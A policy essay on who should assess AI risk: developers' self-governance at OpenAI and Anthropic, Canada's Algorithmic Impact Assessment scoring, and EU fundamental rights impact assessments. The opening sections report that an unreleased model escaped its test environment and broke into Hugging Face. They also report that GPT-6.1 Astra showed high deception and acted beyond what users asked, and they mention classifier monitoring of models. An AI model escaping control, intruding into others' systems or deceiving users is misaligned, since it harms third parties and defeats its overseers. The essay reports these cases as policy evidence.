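The best argument for leaving the judgment with developers is that nobody else can see as much of their systems. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by adding classifiers to its most capable models, small programs that read a model's internal signals at every token, or fragment of a word, and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the classifiers require about 20% more computing. An outside assessor who can only type questions into a finished product could not build anything similar.

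Developers can also act quickly. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, put its largest run on hold and moved resources to safety. A regulator would probably have needed a legal basis and a formal notice before it could order the same steps. A developer can also fix a fault for every customer by retraining the model, while a customer such as a welfare office can only stop using it.

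OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes rule against its own system. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said tests had shown high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Users would have found such faults late, and a regulator probably later still. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

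This is one case, and it came about six weeks after OpenAI had publicly slowed its training over the Hugging Face breach, when a second failure would have been especially embarrassing. Nobody outside the company knows what standard it applied. The nearest published standard, in the Preparedness Framework, allows a developer to argue that a model is safe if it shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficiently minimal. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may have fixed the fault, which would be self-control working as its defenders say it should, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it lowered its standard instead.

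The Hugging Face breach counts against the argument from knowledge. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had better information about the model than anyone else and still misjudged it. Most safety frameworks concentrate on the decision to release a model, but this harm came before any such decision. OpenAI seems to recognize this problem. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the Astra decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind.

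Developers are also better placed than outsiders to judge their models, partly because they decide how much outsiders can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Why the developer may get it wrong

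Suppose a developer could spend two more months testing a hiring tool. The delay would cost it €2 million in profit but prevent €5 million of harm to applicants whom the tool would otherwise wrongly reject. The developer expects to bear a tenth of that harm through legal claims and lost customers, so waiting would save it only €500,000, and it releases the tool. If the applicants' losses count in full, waiting is worth €3 million, minus whatever employers who want the tool now would lose. The developer's most profitable choice would also be the best one overall only if it expected to bear at least 40% of the harm.

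Few rejected applicants can prove what happened to them, so the real share may be well under a tenth. It probably shrinks further as harms get larger. No company could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so none faces the full cost of the disasters its safety framework addresses. This matters even if everyone is honest, because the €5 million is an estimate made by someone who works for the person who would lose the €2 million.

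Secrecy makes a bad decision hard to notice. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping its release, which the company confirmed the same day. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with any redactions it considers necessary, but it makes no such promise about models it holds back or doubts it overcame. Even basic facts can be disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

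A developer can also change its own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists both conditions for halting development and procedures for changing the policy as common features of developers' safety policies. A developer that approaches one of its own limits can therefore legitimately change it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, development must halt when a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its first Astra model might have reached that threshold. It announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and described stronger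 safeguards for the model. This was consistent with the framework, which had always left OpenAI to specify the safeguards and whose 2025 version had predicted an update before any model reached the threshold. But it meant that OpenAI itself decided how long the halt lasted.

Anthropic (2026) also lists versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy, so there were five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes thresholds, updated since the previous report, for the dangers of automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the company's risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed that conclusion in October and tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

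Developers sometimes have good reason to rewrite their rules often. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, and it would be negligent to keep rules from then for the models of 2026. Some changes also tighten control. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes each new version with the changes marked, so critics can see what it dropped. But neither company needs anyone outside it to agree before it changes a limit. A rule that a looser threshold can't apply to the model that prompted it would remove much of the suspicion, though it would delay some models that are safe.

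### Assessments inside ordinary companies

Most developers' reviews are more routine than OpenAI's. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes* summarises research on more than 60 companies that build or buy AI. Typically, a new use, a design change or a legal duty triggers a review. Staff then gather information about the model and its data, weigh risks against benefits, and choose and test safeguards. Companies often repeat the process as the system changes. The chief privacy officer increasingly runs it, with help from lawyers and engineers.

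Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, these companies include benefits in their assessments. They weigh efficiency and better predictions against inaccuracy, bias and misuse, and more of them now use a matrix that compares risk with benefit. Like a single total, such a matrix can hide who bears the harm. The research also found that the companies struggle to measure whether their safeguards work, so their estimates of residual risk are partly guesswork.

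Many of the companies couldn't get enough information from the underlying model's developer, either because the developer kept it secret or because nobody could explain how the model worked. This is good evidence that developers know most. It also points to a problem with Article 43, since a small company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model may have to certify a system it only partly understands.

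When risk managers recommend restrictions, business units sometimes resist, and senior managers then decide. The companies have no standard process for this. In some, a legal or ethics team is responsible for the risk, and in others the business team that wants the product is. Selbst's worry that companies will comply on paper and change nothing is most plausible in the second group, because the team responsible for the risk also has a sales target.

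Nobody seems to have measured how often these reviews stop a product. Companies have little reason to publish the number, and it would be hard to interpret if they did. If a company reviewed 200 products in a year, cancelled two and changed 60, the 1% cancellation rate would make the review look weak. But the 60 changes might include the removal of a feature that would have harmed thousands of people, or they might all be additions to the user manual.

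Knowing how often senior managers overrule a recommendation to restrict or delay a system would help more. OpenAI's process should produce a record of this, because an advisory group makes recommendations and the CEO decides. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, but OpenAI has not promised the public the same access.

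## Government departments score their own systems in Canada

When a Canadian federal department wants software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a permit, its staff must score the software on a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and publish the result. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department needs and who has to approve the launch. Departments therefore disclose more than most developers do. But the department that wants the system also answers the questions, and even the highest score does not rule a system out.

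The AIA is part of a directive from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. Civil servants in the board's Secretariat maintain the questionnaire. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies whenever a system makes or supports a decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

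The directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision, if software gave the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. It also covers pilots that affect real clients, whereas the 2025 US memo exempts many pilots. If a Canadian federal department ran the welfare office's fraud software, it would have to complete an AIA.

### Adding up the points

Staff answer 65 questions about risk, in six groups. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the maximum score for each group:

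| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Most of what earlier sections called social costs belongs in the impact group. Its questions cover effects on people's rights, dignity, health and income, how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them. The data questions, on matters such as personal information and the number of data sources, carry slightly more points. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%. A real system that harmful would also pick up points in other groups, but a lot of the score still depends on how complicated the software is.

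A score of up to 25% means Level I, 26–50% Level II, 51–75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as bias testing, audit trails, privacy protection and consultation. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) takes 15% off its risk score.

Suppose the department scores the fraud software at 95 risk points:

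95 ÷ 169 = 56%, which is Level III.

With 62 mitigation points, it can take off the 15%:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%, which is Level II.

With 61 mitigation points, the software stays in Level III. The deduction is all or nothing, so a department that earns 30 points for its safeguards gets no deduction, the same as a department with no safeguards.

For most scores the deduction makes no difference to the level. It matters only just above each boundary. If the department rounds its percentages to whole numbers, these are the scores where it matters:

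| Risk points | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 44–50 | II | I |
| 86–100 | III | II |
| 128–150 | IV | III |

A department with good safeguards would need more than 150 of the 169 points to end up in Level IV.

Rewarding safeguards makes sense in principle, since a system with audit trails, tested data and a working appeals process is safer than one without. But some of the points reward departments for things they must do anyway. On one published form, a department earned two points for having a process for clients to challenge decisions and two more for documented bias tests, although the directive requires recourse and bias testing at every level. Departments complete the AIA at the design stage and again before launch, so complying with the directive in between can raise the mitigation score and lower the system's level.

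Many of the safeguard questions are also about whether a procedure exists, as a student in Johnson and Heidari's experiment noticed. On the same form, a log of when officers overrode the software was worth one point. If the promise to keep that log earned the fraud software its 62nd point, the department would no longer need a human to make the final decisions.

The Secretariat also tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious on safeguard questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but on risk questions it can understate the risk. A department that has never studied how wrongful investigations affect people's health would tick "little to no impact", the same answer as a department that had studied it and found no effect. The fraud software's 95 points are only ten above the top of Level II, so a few such gaps could move it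 down a level without any safeguards.

Some questions work differently. The Secretariat's 2025 wording lets staff answer "Unsure" on whether the training data is representative or biased, and gives them a box to explain. Staff also have to explain most of their impact ratings, so a careful reader could spot an unsupported one. The rule still rewards departments for not knowing the answers where that matters most. Requiring staff to choose the highest-scoring option when they are unsure would give departments a reason to find out.

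### What the level changes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches more requirements to each higher level. These are the main ones in its 2023 text:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
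| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
| Special approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the official who runs the department. The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, so the approval rules need checking against the current text. Later guidance keeps the same minimum numbers of reviewers and still bases the required human involvement on the system's impact level.

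At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test for bias, monitor results, tell clients how to challenge a decision and publish information on how well the system works. At Level I they only have to publish a general explanation of common results, but from Level II they must also explain the decision to anyone who is denied a benefit.

The requirements change most between Levels II and III. With a score of 48% (Level II), the fraud software could refuse a claim without an officer's involvement, and the manager of the benefits program could launch it without approval from anyone more senior. At 56% (Level III), an officer would have to make each final decision and the deputy head would have to approve the launch.

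That officer may be a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat software's output as objective. An officer with forty more files to get through will probably agree with a red flag beside a name.

Of the tests described earlier, the levels look most like a risk threshold, but reaching a higher one only adds safeguards. Unlike the 2024 US memo, the Canadian directive has no pass mark. A system that scored all 169 points would go to the Treasury Board, whose ministers could refuse it for any reason they found convincing. That gives the riskiest decisions to people whom voters can remove, and who therefore have more legitimacy than a developer's chief executive. The directive leaves those ministers to decide how much benefit would justify a Level IV system.

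### A completed form

Employment Insurance (EI) pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. Staff have to recalculate a claim when new information about it arrives. They have had about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning model that the department trained to reduce the backlog. The model predicts whether a recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the department can close the cases with no predicted change and give officers the rest.

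The form uses an older version of the AIA, but the arithmetic is the same. The model scored 30 risk points. Eighteen came from questions about data, nine from questions about impact, two from the consequences of not using the system, and one because the decision concerned social assistance. The department earned 29 mitigation points, too few for the deduction, so the final score stayed at 30 and the model was rated Level I. On the current scale, 30 points is 18%.

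The written answers are much less convincing than the arithmetic. The department answered six different questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It used that paragraph to describe the public benefit, to explain why it preferred automation, and to justify its ratings of "little to no impact" on people's rights and on their dignity and privacy. A lighter workload is a reason to want the model, but it isn't evidence of how the model's mistakes would affect claimants.

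Asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, the department answered no, although many of them had recently lost their income.

The form does identify the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as "no change" when the person is owed more money. It also reports that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, but doesn't make clear which of two things this means. If a tenth of the claims the model marks as unchanged do involve a change, then closing 100,000 of them leaves 10,000 mistakes, some of which affect people who are owed money. If the model instead catches 90% of the truly unchanged claims and sends the rest to officers, most of its errors only take up staff time.

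The department planned random spot checks by staff, and promised that an officer would do the recalculation if a claimant asked about their file. But Level I doesn't require the department to notify clients, so claimants may not know that software closed their case and would then have little reason to ask.

Level I may still be the right result, because the claims were old, an underpayment can be corrected, and clearing the backlog could get money sooner to people who had been waiting for it. Publishing the form also lets outsiders find the pasted paragraph, which they couldn't do with most companies' reviews. One form can't show how typical such answers are, but it does show that a department could publish a form containing them.

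### Where the benefits went

The AIA collects a fair amount of information about benefits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the version that followed the directive's fourth review, requires staff to describe the clients' needs, the expected good to clients and to Canadian society, and the advantages to the department. Staff also report current performance against targets and the change they expect from the system. This is an improvement because anyone can later compare the expected change with the result. Staff must also say whether they considered doing the job without automation and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system.

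None of this is weighed against the risk score. On the EI form, the department answered that the model would be "very effective" at meeting clients' needs, but that answer scored zero points, so it did not affect the level. When asked about trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's aims, the department answered "No trade-offs."

For a few months, it seemed that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat would have departments weigh a system's benefits against its impacts. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), its draft for the fourth review, ended the impact section with a question on whether the system's effectiveness in meeting client needs would "exceed the potential impacts" that staff had just listed. The question would have been the AIA's closest equivalent to a net benefit test. It counted only benefits to clients, so a department couldn't have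 offset harm to them with savings in its own budget.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on the draft from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025 (*Consultations on the 4th Review*, 2024). The question is missing from the impact section of the spring 2025 text.

How much was lost is debatable. Staff who have spent months on a project are unlikely to write that its harms exceed its benefits, so nearly every form would probably have had the same answer. But even a predictable "yes" would have put the judgment in writing, near an official's name, and a claimants' group could then have demanded the reasoning. The AIA now lists benefits and harms in separate sections, and nobody has to say whether one outweighs the other.

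The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed two stronger rules. One would have required departments to ensure that automated systems had "clear benefits to departmental clients and Canadian society" and posed no undue risks. The other would have let the government's Chief Information Officer define unacceptable uses, such as emotion recognition, scoring people on their social behaviour, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit an offence. Real-time facial recognition in public spaces was another example, with limited exceptions where the benefit outweighed the risk of harm, so applying that ban would still have required weighing the two.

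The government seems not to have adopted either rule, at least not in the general policy and directive on digital services, where the draft had placed them. The Treasury Board amended both documents in August 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital and the Directive* (2025) matches the old clause numbers to the new ones, and the numbers the draft gave the two rules aren't among them. The only clauses without an old number are in a section on internal government services. The spring 2025 AIA also leaves out a draft question on whether the system fell under the proposed list of unacceptable uses.

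The government kept other parts of the review. Departments must now approve their AIA as well as complete it. The draft would also have required a senior official to sign a summary of how the system is fair, effective and compliant, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The government probably adopted some form of this requirement, because the current AIA guidance cites a reporting clause with the number the draft gave to the summary, and the 2023 directive has no clause with that number.

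### Reviewers chosen by the department

From Level II upwards, outside experts review the system before launch, mainly using a checklist of about fifty questions. One question, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist*, is similar to the one that is no longer in the AIA. Reviewers say whether the department "adequately considered whether the benefits of the system exceed potential harms". A reviewer could answer yes even if the department considered this carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. Reviewers assess the department's reasoning, but the department still weighs the benefits against the harms.

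The review is a real check on the score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first compare the AIA answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new AIA, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They then look at data quality, bias testing, privacy, security and the model itself. A Level IV system needs at least two independent reports.

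When a department wrongly scores a system as Level I, no reviewer sees it, so review misses the scoring errors that most need catching. The EI model had no review. The Secretariat could close much of this gap by having an expert check a random sample of Level I forms each year, which would probably take a few days per form.

The department finds the reviewers, vets them and writes their contract. It can choose from other government bodies, universities, civil society groups and private vendors. The Secretariat lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, but allows it if it is fair and documented. The Secretariat also recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions are sensible, but a reviewer who hopes for another contract still has a reason to give a favourable review, though a weaker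 one for a salaried professor than for a consultancy.

Reviewers can describe a problem as "major", meaning that it often requires substantial changes before launch, but they can't block the launch. The department writes a response and can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, who is also responsible for the AIA, considers the report and the response before the system goes live. Departments must publish the review, or a summary if there are security, privacy or intellectual property concerns. The Secretariat only encourages them to publish the response, so the public may learn what the expert recommended but not what the department did about it.

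### Visa applicants and the form

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident visas by complexity. The software can decide on its own that an applicant is eligible, but officers make every refusal, screen the remaining applicants for admissibility and make the final decision. Officers don't see the software's rules or analysis, which is a good safeguard against automation bias.

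IRCC's AIA put the system in Level II. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared that AIA and the expert review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. In the AIA, IRCC rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the law.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, did the expert review. It called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear", praised the decision-tree model for its transparency, and recommended that IRCC also try more complex methods. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers concentrated on the modelling, so their review is reassuring about the software but contains little about what happens to applicants.

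Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Only about 5% of the posts, roughly 160, fell into the three groups specifically about this type of visa. Applicants swapped guesses about how much money they needed to show and whether a US visa would help. One user said officials had refused a friend for insufficient funds, though the friend had set aside C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another user was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but IRCC had already refused them once. Others reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

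These accounts are a good record of what waiting and refusal do to people, and of how little applicants know about the criteria. They are weak evidence about the software, because officers made the refusals and the posts can't show whether the software sent a given file to a slower queue. People whose visas arrived on time probably post less, and Das and colleagues don't treat the posts as representative. They also couldn't retrieve deleted posts, which may have included the most sensitive cases. If the automatic findings save officers time, applicants in the slower queues might wait less than before. IRCC could settle whether they do by publishing waiting times for each queue, by nationality, from before and after it introduced the system.

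The comparison does expose an ambiguity in the AIA, on which staff rate the impact of "the decision". On the older version, which the EI program used, they first described the decisions "that will be automated". For the visa system, those decisions are sorting files and finding some applicants eligible, so a low rating makes sense. The newer wording covers any administrative decision that the software supports, which would be the visa decision itself. That decision can determine whether somebody's parents are there for the birth of a child, so "little to no impact" would be much harder to defend for the same software.

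Das and colleagues also point out that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, and that IRCC often notes on its form that the documents behind its answers aren't public. An applicant who finds the form can learn that IRCC tests for bias, but not what the results were.

### Outside the directive

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding law. It also does not cover national security systems, although the Secretariat urges departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. A department can request an exception from a government review board if its assistant deputy minister and chief information officer agree.

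The directive's April 2020 cut-off exempts older systems until a department significantly changes them. IRCC has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries for officers. Immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and gave generic reasons for refusals. IRCC says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. Those points would not exempt a new tool, because the Secretariat's guide lists systems that summarize client information among those the directive covers. Chinook may be exempt because of its age, unless IRCC has changed it significantly since April 2020.

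Private companies have no duties under the directive. A bank can use the same fraud model as a federal department without scoring it or publishing anything. The directive affects private developers only through their government contracts. Under the 2023 text, a department that buys proprietary software must secure the government's right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors. This partly solves the problem described in the previous section, where customers couldn't find out how a developer's model worked.

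When an institution bound by the directive ignores it, the consequences range from extra training to financial penalties for officials and limits on the institution's powers. By the third review, in 2022–23, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone, according to Bitar and colleagues. This may not mean that every department complied, since the same review found that departments had published only five AIAs since the directive took effect in 2019. The reviewers suggested that the number was low because the rules covered only new systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the directive.

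The last explanation is the most worrying, because an official who has never heard of the form won't fill it in, and the public register of completed forms won't show that it is missing. The signed summaries have the same weakness, since they come only from departments that already know the rules. The Secretariat is also in an awkward position, because the same office checks compliance and helps departments complete the AIA, and it depends on their goodwill to learn about new systems.

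Somebody would have to work out which systems should have an AIA. The obvious starting point is the government's AI Register, which lists 409 systems, although many of them may not be involved in decisions about people. For each one that is, the Secretariat could ask the department for its AIA or a written explanation of why it doesn't need one.

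## Deployers assess high-risk systems under EU law

Unlike Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act applies to banks and insurers. Article 27 requires some of them, along with public bodies, to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The organisation doing the assessment knows how it will use the software, for example whether it will freeze people's payments during a fraud check. But it also wants the software, and it doesn't need anyone's agreement to go ahead.

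The duty starts on 2 December 2027, so there are no compulsory FRIAs yet. The closest evidence comes from data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which EU organisations have had to write since 2018, and from a Dutch trial.

### Who has to write one

The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, requires two groups of deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services need one for almost any use on the Act's list of high-risk uses, apart from critical infrastructure such as power grids. Other deployers need one only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

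A city that ranks job applicants with software must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a supermarket chain that uses the same software on ten times as many applicants doesn't have to. A bank needs one for its credit scores but not for its hiring tool. A public hospital doesn't need one for AI inside a medical device, unless the device's use is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this limited scope. One defence is that a job applicant can try another employer, while a benefit claimant can't try another state. That defence gets weaker as more employers buy the same few hiring tools.

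A deployer also has nothing to assess if the developer concludes that its product poses no significant risk and exempts itself from the high-risk rules. The 2026 amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, kept the developer's duty to register such a system in the EU database but shortened the entry. According to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, the public entry will no longer have to give the developer's reasons or the countries where it sells the system, which a claimants' group would want to know if it were trying to find out why its welfare office has no fundamental rights impact assessment.

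### What goes into it

A FRIA has six parts. The deployer describes:

1. how it will use the system in its own procedures, in line with the purpose the developer intended
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the developer has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the system
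6. what it will do if the harm happens, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

The fraud model from earlier flags 500 of 10,000 applicants, 400 of them honest. In its FRIA, the welfare office could write that it will score every applicant once. It could name the ethnic group that makes up a fifth of applicants and state that 15% of its members will face a wrongful investigation, compared with 1.25% of everyone else, and that some of them will miss rent payments. It could add that a clerk looks at each flag and that complaints go to the team manager. That FRIA would be complete and unusually honest, and Article 27 would allow the office to start using the model the next morning.

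None of the six parts covers benefits. The office doesn't have to say how much fraud it expects to catch, whether it considered flagging 250 people instead, or why the gain is worth the harm. It doesn't even have to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, which Article 9 requires of developers. Canada's form has boxes for the expected benefits, but the answers don't affect the score.

A court may still weigh the benefits against the costs under other law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities when they apply EU law, so the office may have to show in court that the interference with people's rights was necessary and proportionate, and the claimants could cite the written 15% figure as evidence. The Charter is less help against a private bank, which a rejected borrower would probably have to challenge under discrimination or data protection law.

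A deployer must complete a FRIA before first use and update it afterwards if the deployer "considers" that one of the six parts has changed. There is no fixed interval for updates, such as the two years Reisman and colleagues suggested, and a deployer that doesn't look for changes will find few. For example, the office would find the ethnic gap in the fraud model only if it sorted its flags by ethnicity. The Omnibus now allows deployers to process such sensitive data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards, but it states that they are not obliged to.

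In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or on an assessment by the developer, and the deployer decides whether the cases are similar. Copying an assessment is sensible for two cities with the same procedures. But if a city that freezes payments during an investigation copied the FRIA of a city that keeps paying, its assessment would leave out the worst harm.

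### Notifying the authority

After completing the FRIA, the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Deployers may be exempt when an authority has let a system into use early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for an answer, and it doesn't give the authority a deadline, a duty to reply or a power to refuse. Anadarko, by contrast, needed a federal permit before it could drill in Wyoming.

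The authority isn't powerless. It can investigate a system that endangers people's rights and order changes or withdrawal under other parts of the Act, and a frank FRIA might well prompt it to. But it would need to prove its case under those other rules, and it would need to have read the FRIA first. If a country's deployers sent in 3,000 a year and an official spent one day on each, reading them would take about 14 full-time staff. (The figure of 3,000 is invented, and nobody yet knows the real number.)

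Skipping the FRIA may also cost deployers little. The Act lists the breaches that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list covers deployers' general duties, such as following the developer's instructions, but not Article 27, which requires the FRIA. The Omnibus added an entry on sharing information between companies but still left out the FRIA. Each country can set its own penalty for breaching Article 27, so the amount will depend on where the deployer is. The EU's AI Office can also fine for unlisted breaches, but only within its remit, which leaves most banks and welfare offices to national authorities.

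Public authorities have to register their use of a listed system in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings, but the public can't see entries on policing and migration. Banks and insurers don't have to register. A national equality body can get a bank's FRIA if it needs the document for its work, but it has to suspect a problem before it asks. Under the Omnibus, it also has to request the document through the market surveillance authority, which EDRi says makes oversight slower and less independent.

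### The new timetable

Article 27 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that developers need were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The high-risk rules now start in stages:

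| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit and welfare, including the FRIA |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (no FRIA) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The lack of standards is a better reason to delay developers' duties than deployers' duties. A developer can't easily certify a product against standards that don't exist, but a welfare office doesn't need standards to describe whom it will investigate. The office would, however, have had to work without the official template and without some of the information the developer must supply.

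For private deployers, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the date of the first unit counts. Suppose a developer sells a credit-scoring product to one bank in November 2027 and to forty more over the next three years, without significantly changing the design. The preamble allows the later sales "without any additional obligations", so the forty banks would apparently not have to do a FRIA either, even though none of them had used the product before the duty began. EDRi points out that this gives developers a reason to get systems onto the market before the deadline.

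Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line with the AI Act. A welfare office that starts using a fraud model in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before completing a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). By then it would have signed the contract, trained the clerks and perhaps moved the staff who used to pick files at random, so the decision to use the model would be hard to reverse. But the office could report three years of real investigations instead of the developer's forecasts. The 2030 deadline suggests that the office would still have to do the FRIA, since the deadline would mean little for deployers if their duties had lapsed. The Act could be clearer, though, and an office that wanted to avoid the work might argue that Article 27 covers only the "first use", which has already happened.

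### The template

The AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for deployers' fundamental rights impact assessments, and it published a draft on 16 November 2026. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool. A draft notice explains who needs to write an assessment and when.

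Many deployers will need the help. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which contributed to the draft, has found that many organisations that develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights at stake is still low (FRA, 2025). A bank's compliance team will probably think of privacy and discrimination but may overlook the right to an effective remedy, which matters to a borrower who can't find out why the bank refused the loan.

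The draft template follows the six parts of Article 27, so it has no separate step for weighing benefits against harms. It can't set a pass mark, because the Act doesn't contain one, but it could include a box for the deployer's reasons for going ahead. Johnson and Heidari's students mostly worried about the harms their template mentioned, and officials with a deadline will probably also keep to what the form covers.

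### What DPIAs show

The welfare office's fraud model would need a DPIA as well as a FRIA. The two documents overlap, but the older one is stricter in several ways:

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | Not among the six parts |
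| Affected people's views | Required "where appropriate" | Only suggested, in the preamble |
| Contact with the authority | Consultation before starting, if a high risk remains | Notification of every FRIA |
| Maximum EU fine for skipping it | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None listed |

(Countries can spare their public bodies from the GDPR's fines, so the last row says more about banks than about welfare offices.)

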